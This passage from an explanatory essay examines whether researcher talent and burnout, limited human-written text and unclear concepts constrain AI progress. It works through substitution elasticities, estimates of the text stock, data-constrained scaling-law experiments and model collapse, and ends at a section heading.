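# Do researcher burnout, a shortage of training data and unclear concepts limit AI progress?

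## What it means for an input to limit AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) models improve as developers use more computing power, train on more and better data, and do more research into how to build them. Each of these inputs costs money and can run short. People who doubt that recent progress will last often point to inputs other than computing hardware. They argue that the field has too few first-rate researchers and wears out the ones it has, that developers have used up most of the good text on the internet, or that nobody understands intelligence clearly enough to know what to build next.

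Researcher burnout, a shortage of training data and unclear concepts could all be real problems and still have little effect on the pace of AI development. How much each one slows development depends on how much developers have of the other inputs, and on how easily something else can replace what is missing.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of these models into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect text, images and other material, filter it and remove duplicates. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model then learns to predict text by working through billions or trillions of examples. Developers measure this text in tokens, each about three quarters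 of an English word. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The model then goes through post-training, which adapts it to particular uses. Some of this is further training on worked examples. A growing part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. A simulated task with an automatic grader is called an RL environment. Developers also use synthetic data, which a model has written or rewritten. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. As a result, developers now need tasks and a reliable way to mark them for RL, as well as web pages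 for pretraining.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers also need computing power for research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs behind released models took only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The estimates have wide margins and measure dollars rather than operations, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies, despite their very different sizes. Experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use for experiments, is therefore a separate input.

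Research mostly yields algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. The name is a little misleading because, as the research institute Epoch AI notes, better data may account for most of the measured gain.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) connects these inputs in two steps. Researchers, experimental compute and existing AI systems produce better algorithms. Those algorithms, with training compute and data, then produce a more capable model. A shortage of researchers affects the development of algorithms, while a shortage of data affects what those algorithms can achieve in training, so a laboratory could have one shortage without the other.

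### Scarce, slowing or stopping

The binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits production, so adding more of it speeds production, while adding more of the other inputs does little. Suppose a bakery's only oven bakes 200 loaves a day. After a poor harvest, the price of flour doubles, and the miller rations the bakery to enough for 300 loaves a day. Flour is scarce, but the oven is the binding constraint, because a second oven would add 100 loaves a day and a bigger flour ration would add none.

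If the ration drops to enough flour for 150 loaves, flour becomes the binding constraint and the shortage slows the bakery. Production stops only if deliveries end and the baker has no rye or other flour to use instead.

The same distinctions apply to AI, and each claim needs its own proof. A high price or a shrinking stock can show that an input is scarce. Showing that the scarcity slows progress requires comparing the actual pace with the pace that a larger supply would have allowed. Showing that it stops progress is much harder, because it also requires ruling out every substitute.

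Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that a shortage of high-quality web text held progress back in 2025, but that the overall pace kept up because new techniques such as RL made up the difference. (An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems; Forethought is a research group that studies it.) This is an inference, since nobody observed a 2025 with more text. A steady trend can't show whether a shortage of one input slowed progress, because gains from another may have offset it. Anyone who claims such a slowdown therefore needs better evidence than the trend.

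It can be uncertain which input limits progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out. In the model, progress depends on the share of research tasks the systems can do at all and on how much work they do per unit of compute. Whichever of these improves more slowly sets the long-run pace, however fast the other improves. Work per unit of compute was the likely bottleneck in 80% of the simulations.

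### How easily one input replaces another

The inputs to AI research can partly replace each other, unlike flour and an oven in baking. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe both sides of the dispute over how far researchers can replace compute: more researchers can save compute by designing better experiments and trying ideas at small scale first, but someone eventually has to test the ideas, which takes compute.

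The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute and laboratories respond by using about 5% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is about 0.5. If they use about 20% more, it is about 2. Economists call the inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1, in which case the scarcer input holds back output, and substitutes when it is above 1.

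Whitfill and Wu build this into a standard formula, in which the elasticity stays the same however much of each input the firm uses:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here F is research output, K is experimental compute, L is researchers' labour, γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

In a simple example, compute and the number of researchers have equal weight and both start at 1. Compute then rises tenfold while the number of researchers stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, ρ is −1, and research output is 1 divided by the average of 1/10 and 1. That average is 0.55, so ten times the compute produces only about 1.8 times as much research.

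| Elasticity of substitution | Research output, compute × 10 | Research output, compute × 100 | Limit with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

If the laboratory that already has ten times the compute doubles one of its inputs, the gain depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the researchers raises output by 83%, while doubling the compute instead raises it by 5%, so talent is plainly the binding constraint. At an elasticity of 2, doubling the compute helps more, raising output by 73%, compared with 21% for doubling the researchers. The laboratory has the same staff and chips in both cases, so a head count alone is not enough to determine whether talent is holding it back.

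How far below 1 the elasticity lies also matters. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same formula to the reverse case, in which compute is fixed and the supply of researchers is unlimited. Progress could then reach at most 2 times today's speed at an elasticity of 0.5, 32 times at 0.83 and 1,024 times at 0.91. Compute and labour are complements at all three values, but only the lowest would keep progress anywhere near its present speed.

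A ceiling of this kind limits the rate of research but does not stop it. The laboratory stuck at twice its former output keeps producing at that rate, although each new idea may take more effort than the last. For elasticities of 1 or less, the formula gives zero output only when one of the inputs is zero.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the formula. Economists usually estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, as Forethought points out, while arguments about AI apply them to changes by factors of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, possibly because firms reorganise to use more of whatever is plentiful. The elasticity for AI research itself is unsettled, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is above 1 and the other is below.

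### What exactly is short

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but a complaint about "talent" can refer to at least three different things: the number of people able to do the work, top skill, and research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. Tadepalli points out that under the usual growth model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, with good reason. Part of what the students lack is research taste, and hiring more of them does not supply it. Forethought reports the views of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher matched the best employee instead of the median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that people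 in the field see skill and numbers as separate matters.

Talent can also run short when researchers cannot sustain their effort. Burnout, the exhaustion that follows long overwork, reduces the hours each person can work well, even if nobody leaves the laboratory. It may show up first as poor judgement and only later as resignations, which leave the laboratory short of people or skills. A long queue of applicants does not protect a laboratory if the exhausted researchers are the ones whose judgement the others rely on.

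For data, Forethought separates quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity means more of what a developer already has, such as encyclopaedia articles or programming tasks of the same difficulty. Quality means better demonstrations of the same skills, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematical problems. Coverage means data on skills and knowledge that the existing data lack. For example, a developer may have thousands of finished financial models in spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Training on another trillion words of American web text would do little to improve the answers about Ethiopia.

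The amount of data needed also depends on the learner. Current models are less sample-efficient than people, meaning they need far more data to learn a skill. An idea that improved their sample efficiency would ease a data shortage without more data. Synthetic data can also partly relieve a shortage, mostly in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that where answers can't be checked this way, errors may compound as models learn from the output of earlier models.

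Conceptual problems are harder to measure, because nobody can count clear ideas. The milder ones are muddled terms and tests. Cunningham and colleagues found that writers use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in history, to one that has fully automated the process. Tests may lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the ability they are said to measure. For example, a model that saw the exam questions during training may score well from memory. Such confusion wastes research effort on the wrong targets, so its effect resembles having fewer or less skilled researchers.

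A more serious possibility is that a fundamental idea is missing, and that adding researchers, data and compute to present methods will run into a limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios for 2030 developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In one, progress stalls, possibly for lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs, much as the speed of passenger aircraft rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. In another, progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the easy ones. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, including the one in which progress accelerates. The scenarios illustrate how progress might look if an idea were missing, but they are not evidence that one is.

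### Which evidence bears on which question

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. A count of documents can establish scarcity but provides no information about substitutes. Researchers can measure a slowdown with a training experiment, but usually in models much smaller than those at the frontier.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|
| Counts and projections of human-written text | How much usable text exists, and when might training runs exhaust it? |
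| Experiments that train models on too little data | How much performance does a shortage cost, and how far does repeating the data help? |
| Experiments on the sources of past gains | How much came from better data, better algorithms and more compute? |
| Laboratory spending on expert-made data | What does it cost to fill gaps in quality and coverage? |
| Records of pay, staffing and computing | Do laboratories treat researchers and compute as substitutes or as complements? |
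| Reports and surveys of overwork | How common is exhaustion among AI researchers, and does it reduce what they produce? |
| Trials of AI systems in research work | Which parts of a researcher's job can a machine take over? |
| Surveys of researchers | What do the people doing the work believe is holding them back? |
| Audits of terms and benchmarks | How often do faulty concepts or tests misdirect research? |
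| Arguments that an idea is missing, checked against events | Did current methods fail where critics said they would? |
| Forecasting models | If one input stayed scarce, how much slower would progress be? |

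## Counts and projections of the supply of human text

The best-known evidence for a data shortage is a pair of estimates from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that training datasets would catch up with the stock of high-quality text around 2024. A revision under the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the stock was about thirty times larger and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

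Training does not consume text, and any number of models can learn from the same page, so "running out" is a slightly misleading phrase. Villalobos and colleagues asked when a single training run would use a dataset as large as the whole stock. After that point, a developer can still train on everything people have published, but the next model can't have much more of it than the last one.

### How the estimate works

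Nobody has a full list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred the size of Google's index from the frequency of 100 ordinary words. They measured how common each word is in a large sample of cleaned web pages. If a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, a free archive that many developers start from, covers 75 billion addresses.

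At roughly 2,000 tokens a page, 250 billion pages hold about 500 trillion tokens. Developers discard most web text as spam, boilerplate or duplicates, which lowers the usable total. They can also train a model on the same text several times with little loss (the next section covers the experiments), which raised the estimate by a factor of two to five. After both adjustments, the estimate of the "effective" stock was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Without the allowance for repetition, the central estimate would be 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text.

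That wide range is justified. Google's API returned counts about twice as high as its ordinary search page did for the same words. The index may also under-represent the web outside the West. The index's size has fluctuated around a stable average for a decade even though the number of internet users kept growing, possibly because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive.

In the 2022 version, Villalobos and colleagues instead estimated how far each component of developers' best datasets could grow. Those datasets were then roughly half scraped web content and half books, scientific papers, news and code. Their estimate was about 10 trillion tokens. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than hand-picked collections, which raised the estimated stock about fivefold. That increase and the factor for repetition account for most of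 the rise to 300 trillion.

The first forecast projected demand well but set the limit on supply too low. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, so datasets reached the limit roughly on schedule, and then they grew past it. The 2024 estimate could also prove too low, but there is less room for this because it already draws on the entire indexed web, whereas the 2022 limit left out most of the web as low-quality text.

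### The arithmetic of the date

The projected date depends on how much text a training run of a given size needs. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. For a simple model, training compute is about six operations per parameter per token:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With a fixed C, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. Villalobos and colleagues assume the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule they took from Hoffmann and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers who trained the Chinchilla model in 2022. Putting N = D/20 into the formula gives C = 0.3 × D², so training on 300 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP.

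The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is that of xAI's Grok 4 in mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The run that would use all the text is 54 times larger than Grok 4's. At fivefold growth that takes 2.5 years, which points to the beginning of 2028. Villalobos and colleagues also arrived at a median year of 2028. (They paired it with 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a figure that goes with a stock of 400 trillion tokens.)

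A tenfold difference in the estimated stock of text moves the projected date by less than three years, because demand grows exponentially while supply barely grows. The same calculation gives the second half of 2026 for a stock of 100 trillion tokens and the middle of 2029 for 1,000 trillion.

Developers' choices about model size matter about as much. Many of them overtrain, which means using more text and fewer parameters than they would under the 20-token rule. The finished model is somewhat worse for its training compute but cheaper to run, which matters to a company that answers millions of customers. Villalobos and colleagues calculated the most profitable degree of overtraining under several assumptions about how customers respond to price and quality. It ranged from almost none to a ratio of tokens to parameters 100 times the recommended one. They considered fivefold overtraining reasonable,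 which takes about 2.2 times as much text for the same compute.

| Tokens per parameter | Overtraining | Compute at which a run uses 300 trillion tokens | Time from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 5 times | 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 years |
| 400 | 20 times | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.6 years |
| 2,000 | 100 times | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | already passed |

The last row is hypothetical: a run as large as Grok 4's, at 2,000 tokens per parameter, would have needed more than 300 trillion tokens. The row for twentyfold overtraining is closer to current practice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, and their ratio of tokens to parameters has grown about threefold a year since 2022.

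That comparison assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model is active at a time. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2025, had 15.5 training tokens per parameter counting all its parameters and 484 counting only the active ones. Compute depends on the active ones. By the 20-token rule, Kimi K2 looks slightly undertrained on the first count and heavily overtrained on the second. The rule comes from dense models and may not apply to mixture-of-experts models.

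The arithmetic also assumes a single stage of training. Reinforcement learning uses compute but hardly any web text, so if a developer spends half of a training run's compute on it, the projected date is about five months later.

### How much text developers have used

Developers of open models often publish the size of their datasets. The largest clear disclosures in Epoch AI's table, which runs to August 2025, are 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4, both from April of that year. These are 12% and 10% of the effective stock. Several later models used less, including Kimi K2 with 16 trillion tokens and GLM 4.5 with 23 trillion. Such datasets include code and some synthetic text, so these percentages overstate the use of human writing.

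The table's entry for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is much larger, at 150 trillion. That is hard to believe, because the table lists 23 trillion for a smaller model in the same family that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger number may have been calculated from training compute, part of which would have gone to reinforcement learning.

For closed models, compute provides the only rough estimate of how many tokens were used in training. Grok 4's compute corresponds to about 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 180 trillion at 400 tokens per parameter, which would be more than half the stock. Both figures are too high if much of the run was reinforcement learning.

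If datasets had kept growing at their long-run rate of 3.7-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, the largest would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2026. No published figure shows such growth. Grok 4 was also still the largest known training run in September 2026, when fivefold annual growth should already have produced one about seven times larger. Companies may have stopped publishing such figures, or they may have used their additional compute for other things. Nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether the projection is on track. The *AI Index Report 2026* still repeats the range of 2026 to 2032, alongside researchers' worries about "peak data", as Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter* notes.

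### Text that developers may not use

Website owners can restrict the use of their text by asking crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, or by forbidding AI training in their terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. It found that between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt rules began to bar crawlers from about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, and from 28% of the text in C4's most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of the text in C4. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers.

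Even if these restrictions made 45% of the effective stock unusable overnight, leaving 165 trillion tokens, full use would come only about nine months earlier. Actual losses are probably smaller, because robots.txt is a request that crawlers can ignore and developers keep copies of what they collected earlier. The restrictions do threaten the quality and freshness of the data, because news sites and forums have more reason to block crawlers than abandoned blogs do.

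Licensing deals fit this reading. In 2024 Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Reddit holds around 600 billion tokens of text, or 0.2% of the effective stock. Google would have had little reason to pay that much for such a small share if tokens were interchangeable. It was buying current conversation between people on subjects that the rest of the web covers badly.

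Court settlements so far concern even smaller amounts of text. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries. At 100,000 tokens a book, those books contain about 50 billion tokens, less than 0.02% of the effective stock. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement made downloading pirated books expensive but did not rule out books as a source of training data. A ruling against training itself in a large jurisdiction would affect the supply far more than any of this.

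### What would happen at full use

Suppose that a developer does reach the end of the stock. It could go on adding parameters while the text stays fixed, which is the opposite of overtraining. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs shows how far this goes:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the part of the model's prediction error that more training resources can remove, and A, B, a and b are constants estimated from experiments. More parameters shrink the first term but not the second, which depends only on the amount of text and so sets a floor on L when that amount is fixed. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding parameters to a model trained on 300 trillion tokens can deliver as much improvement as up to a hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text. This would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Even in this pessimistic case, with no new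 source of data and no better algorithms, progress would slow over three to six years before levelling off, rather than stop suddenly.

Adding more human text would help less than its volume suggests. Social media platforms hold something like a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps hold about as many. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding both to the web would delay the point when all the text is in use by only a year and a half, and doing so would gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos and colleagues therefore looked to synthetic data, learning from images and other kinds of data, and methods that need less text. They expected these efforts to succeed, but people who cite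 the paper's dates often leave that out.

### The "data wall" of late 2024

Some evidence on whether text had run short appeared well before 2026. In November 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* reported that new and larger models at all three companies had improved less than their developers had hoped. It gave the difficulty of finding fresh, high-quality text written by people as one reason. The following month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that pretraining in its existing form would end because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet.

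Models kept improving in 2025 as developers turned to reinforcement learning. If pretraining on more text had been the only way to improve them, general capability should have flattened that year. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, has risen by about 15 points a year since early 2024, faster than before (*Machine Learning Trends* by Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 13 to 18). This is strong evidence that a shortage of text doesn't stop progress, though a shortage may still slow it.

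It is also doubtful that the quantity of text was the problem in 2024. The largest disclosed datasets then held 15 to 18 trillion tokens, which is about 6% of the effective stock and, even on the least generous reading, at most 30% of the distinct text in it. If the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues is even roughly right, developers had plenty of usable text left. Either the remaining text was much less useful than what they already had, or something else was holding back larger training runs.

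A lack of chips may explain the pause in pretraining growth. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, gives it as the main reason. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had for all purposes, according to Epoch AI's Josh You. Repeating the hundredfold increase in compute between earlier generations of models would have taken about 800,000 chips for months. Researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, so a giant pretraining run was a poor use of scarce chips. On this account, the shortage of text was not yet limiting pretraining.

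The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a shortage of chips was the obstacle, pretraining runs should grow again as new data centres open, and text should become the limit some time later. If a shortage of good text was the obstacle, companies should use additional chips mainly for reinforcement learning and for running models for longer. Published figures don't show which explanation is right, because companies rarely say how they divide their compute between these uses.

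The index is also uncertain evidence, because scores could rise while skills that models learn mainly from text improve more slowly. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can mark the answer, and benchmarks tend to use the same kind of question. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest index scores, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A lack of suitable data could be one reason the models fell short, but the test was not designed to find the cause.

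## Experiments on training with too little data

Whether a shortage of text slows progress depends on how much developers can get out of the text they have. Researchers study this by limiting a model to a small part of a large dataset, training it using extra compute, and comparing it with a model that had plenty of fresh text.

### The standard scaling law

Most of these experiments measure a model's loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Researchers calculate the average over text that was not in the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). In full, their formula for the loss is:

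L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The previous section used only the last two terms, the loss added by having too few parameters (N) and too little text (D). Training can't reduce the first term, E, because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) estimated the constants for the web dataset C4. With their values, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 178 billion tokens has a loss of 1.87 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 2.19. Doubling the text would cut the last term by 22% but the total by less than 2%. A small difference in loss can therefore reflect a large difference in data.

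### Repeating the same text

The standard formula assumes that the model reads every token once. A developer who is short of text can train for several epochs, which are full passes over the dataset. To find out what the extra passes are worth, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, in some cases for as many as 1,500 epochs. They then replaced D in the formula with a quantity they called effective data:

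D' = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose their value. The reasoning is that a model learns part of what a text contains on each pass, so less is left to learn on the next one. The best fit was R* = 15.4, which makes each repeat worth about 6% less than the one before.

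Training for four epochs repeats the text three times, so R = 3. The exponential is then 0.823, and 15.4 × 0.177 is about 2.7. Adding the first pass makes four epochs worth 3.7 times the original text. Sixteen epochs are worth 10.6 times the original text, and no number of epochs can be worth more than 16.4 times.

The direct comparisons support the figure for four epochs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. Four epochs also made no significant difference to smaller models' results on 19 language tasks. A developer could apparently replace three quarters of its fresh text with repeated text and get nearly the same results. This does not push back the projected dates, however, because Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for repetition in their estimate of the stock.

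Muennighoff and colleagues also found that they could replace half the text with Python code without harming performance on language tasks. Combining this with four epochs of training would stretch a dataset eightfold. Frontier developers train on a lot of code, so they probably already have part of that gain.

Training for too many epochs can make a model worse by causing it to overfit, which means that it memorises its training text at the expense of patterns that carry over to new text. In the experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, the loss started to rise partway through some runs that repeated their data many times. The formula can't represent a rising loss, so they left most of these runs out of the fit. They suspected that better training settings would solve the problem.

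### Spending more compute on the same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute, and showed that better settings help. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They raised the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew.

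Kim and colleagues gained more by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method known as ensembling. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each performed as well as the ordinary method would have with 3.75 times as much text. They estimated that this figure would rise to 5.17 with unlimited models of unlimited size. The ordinary method already repeated the text for the best number of epochs, so these gains come on top of those from repetition.

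The largest training datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year over the long run, so a one-time gain of 3.75 times is worth about one year of growth. The gain also takes a lot of compute. Even the best single model, which only doubled the value of the text, had 140 times as many parameters as the 20-token rule sets and was trained on the text eight times. This took 1,120 times the compute of one pass with a model of the size the rule sets. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will take more than four years to grow that much.

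The finished system can take less compute to run than an ensemble. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models to generate text, then trained one small model on a mixture of the generated and original text. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

They also repeated the main comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and projected that the advantage would stay about the same with more text. This projection is weak because each of its curves fits three adjustable constants to four data points.

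### The cost of overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, gave overfitting its own term in the formula. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Their simplest version is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens in full, and the fourth adds a penalty for repeating them. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its text. P is a constant. In the runs with repeated data, this formula explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula.

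Raising the weight decay from its usual value of 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, which helps explain why Kim and colleagues found such high values best. Strong weight decay made models worse when they were trained on each text only once. It helps when a developer has a lot of compute relative to the amount of text it has, so the standard settings reflect a time when fresh text was plentiful.

The two formulas at first led to opposite advice. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended spending extra compute mostly on more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, it is better to train a larger model for fewer epochs. In one test with 500 million tokens and equal compute, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three epochs reached a loss of 2.88. A 950-million-parameter model trained for seven epochs, the combination calculated from the older formula, reached 2.96.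 Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the older formula's constants, which came from Hoffmann's experiments and fitted the newer runs badly. After they re-estimated the constants, the older formula also led to larger models.

They also fitted R* to several sets of runs. The table shows what repetition is worth, calculated from their values, as a multiple of the original text.

| Runs used for the fit | R* | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | Upper limit |
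|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues, usual weight decay | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, original fit | 15.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, refitted with runs of up to 64 epochs | 23.8 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 24.8 |

The value of training for four epochs hardly changes from row to row, while the upper limit varies almost threefold. The limit of about 16 therefore comes from particular training settings, not from text itself.

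### Mixing scarce text with plentiful text

Developers seldom need to repeat all their training data. More often, they have plenty of ordinary English web text but little good text in German or mathematics. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, with more than 2,000 training runs at Apple on models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiment, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with as much English as needed.

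The best number of passes over the German text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The models overfitted later than they would have on German alone because they kept seeing new English text. Larger models overfitted sooner than smaller ones but reached a lower loss on German before overfitting began. The four-epoch rule of thumb is therefore too cautious for a developer that is short of one kind of text.

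Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating the best text with accepting slightly worse text. They ranked web pages by quality and used the top 1%, or 26 million tokens, as the scarce data. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss was 2.80. Using the top 10% instead lowered it to 2.33. A narrower selection did better early in training, before repetition made its text less useful. The shortage of high-quality text therefore depends partly on how strictly developers filter, and the best filter becomes less strict as compute grows.

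### Diffusion models

Another response is to change what the model learns to do. An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens that the training program has hidden at random positions in a passage. The program hides different tokens on every pass, so the same text provides a new prediction task each time.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, used 21,345 training runs to study how many passes over the same data diffusion language models can take. The loss eventually rose here too, but much later. By their formula, a model with 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion tokens about 1,100 times before getting worse, and a model with 100 billion about 310 times. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applied the effective-data formula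 to both diffusion and autoregressive models and found that diffusion models do better when data is limited.

The 1,100 passes would take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly an eighth of Grok 4's training compute, so a large laboratory could run them. They may not all be worthwhile, because 1,100 is an extrapolated estimate of the point where further passes start to do harm, and the passes shortly before that point may add almost nothing. Diffusion models also have a disadvantage when text is plentiful, because with a single pass and the same compute, the best diffusion model needs two to five times as much text as the best ordinary model. A developer would have little reason to switch until a shortage of fresh text seriously limited training.

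### Model collapse

Models can also write new training text, but they may then learn from their own mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues described this problem, known as model collapse, in 2024. They considered a chain of models, each trained on text from the previous one. Rare material disappears first, and the output becomes narrower and less accurate with each generation.

Suppose one document in a thousand concerns an unusual disease, and a model has learned this proportion perfectly. If it generates a thousand documents, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease. In that case, a new model trained only on those documents would have no information about the disease, and neither would any later model in the chain.

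Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this depends on discarding the original data. If developers keep the human-written text and add generated text to it, the documents about the disease stay in the training set, and errors no longer build up without limit. Kim and colleagues point out that the comparisons behind this reply did not use equal amounts of compute or data.

Their own experiment supports a stronger version of it. They had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text plus the 200 million original tokens. The new model clearly outperformed the first. The generated text can't have contained facts that were missing from the original data, so the gain must have come from learning the same material more thoroughly. The experiment covered only one round of this process, so it doesn't rule out problems over many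 rounds.

Laboratories have no reason to delete their human-written text, so they are unlikely to experience the worst version of model collapse. They have less control over the web, where new pages increasingly contain unlabelled machine-written text.

### Rewriting existing text

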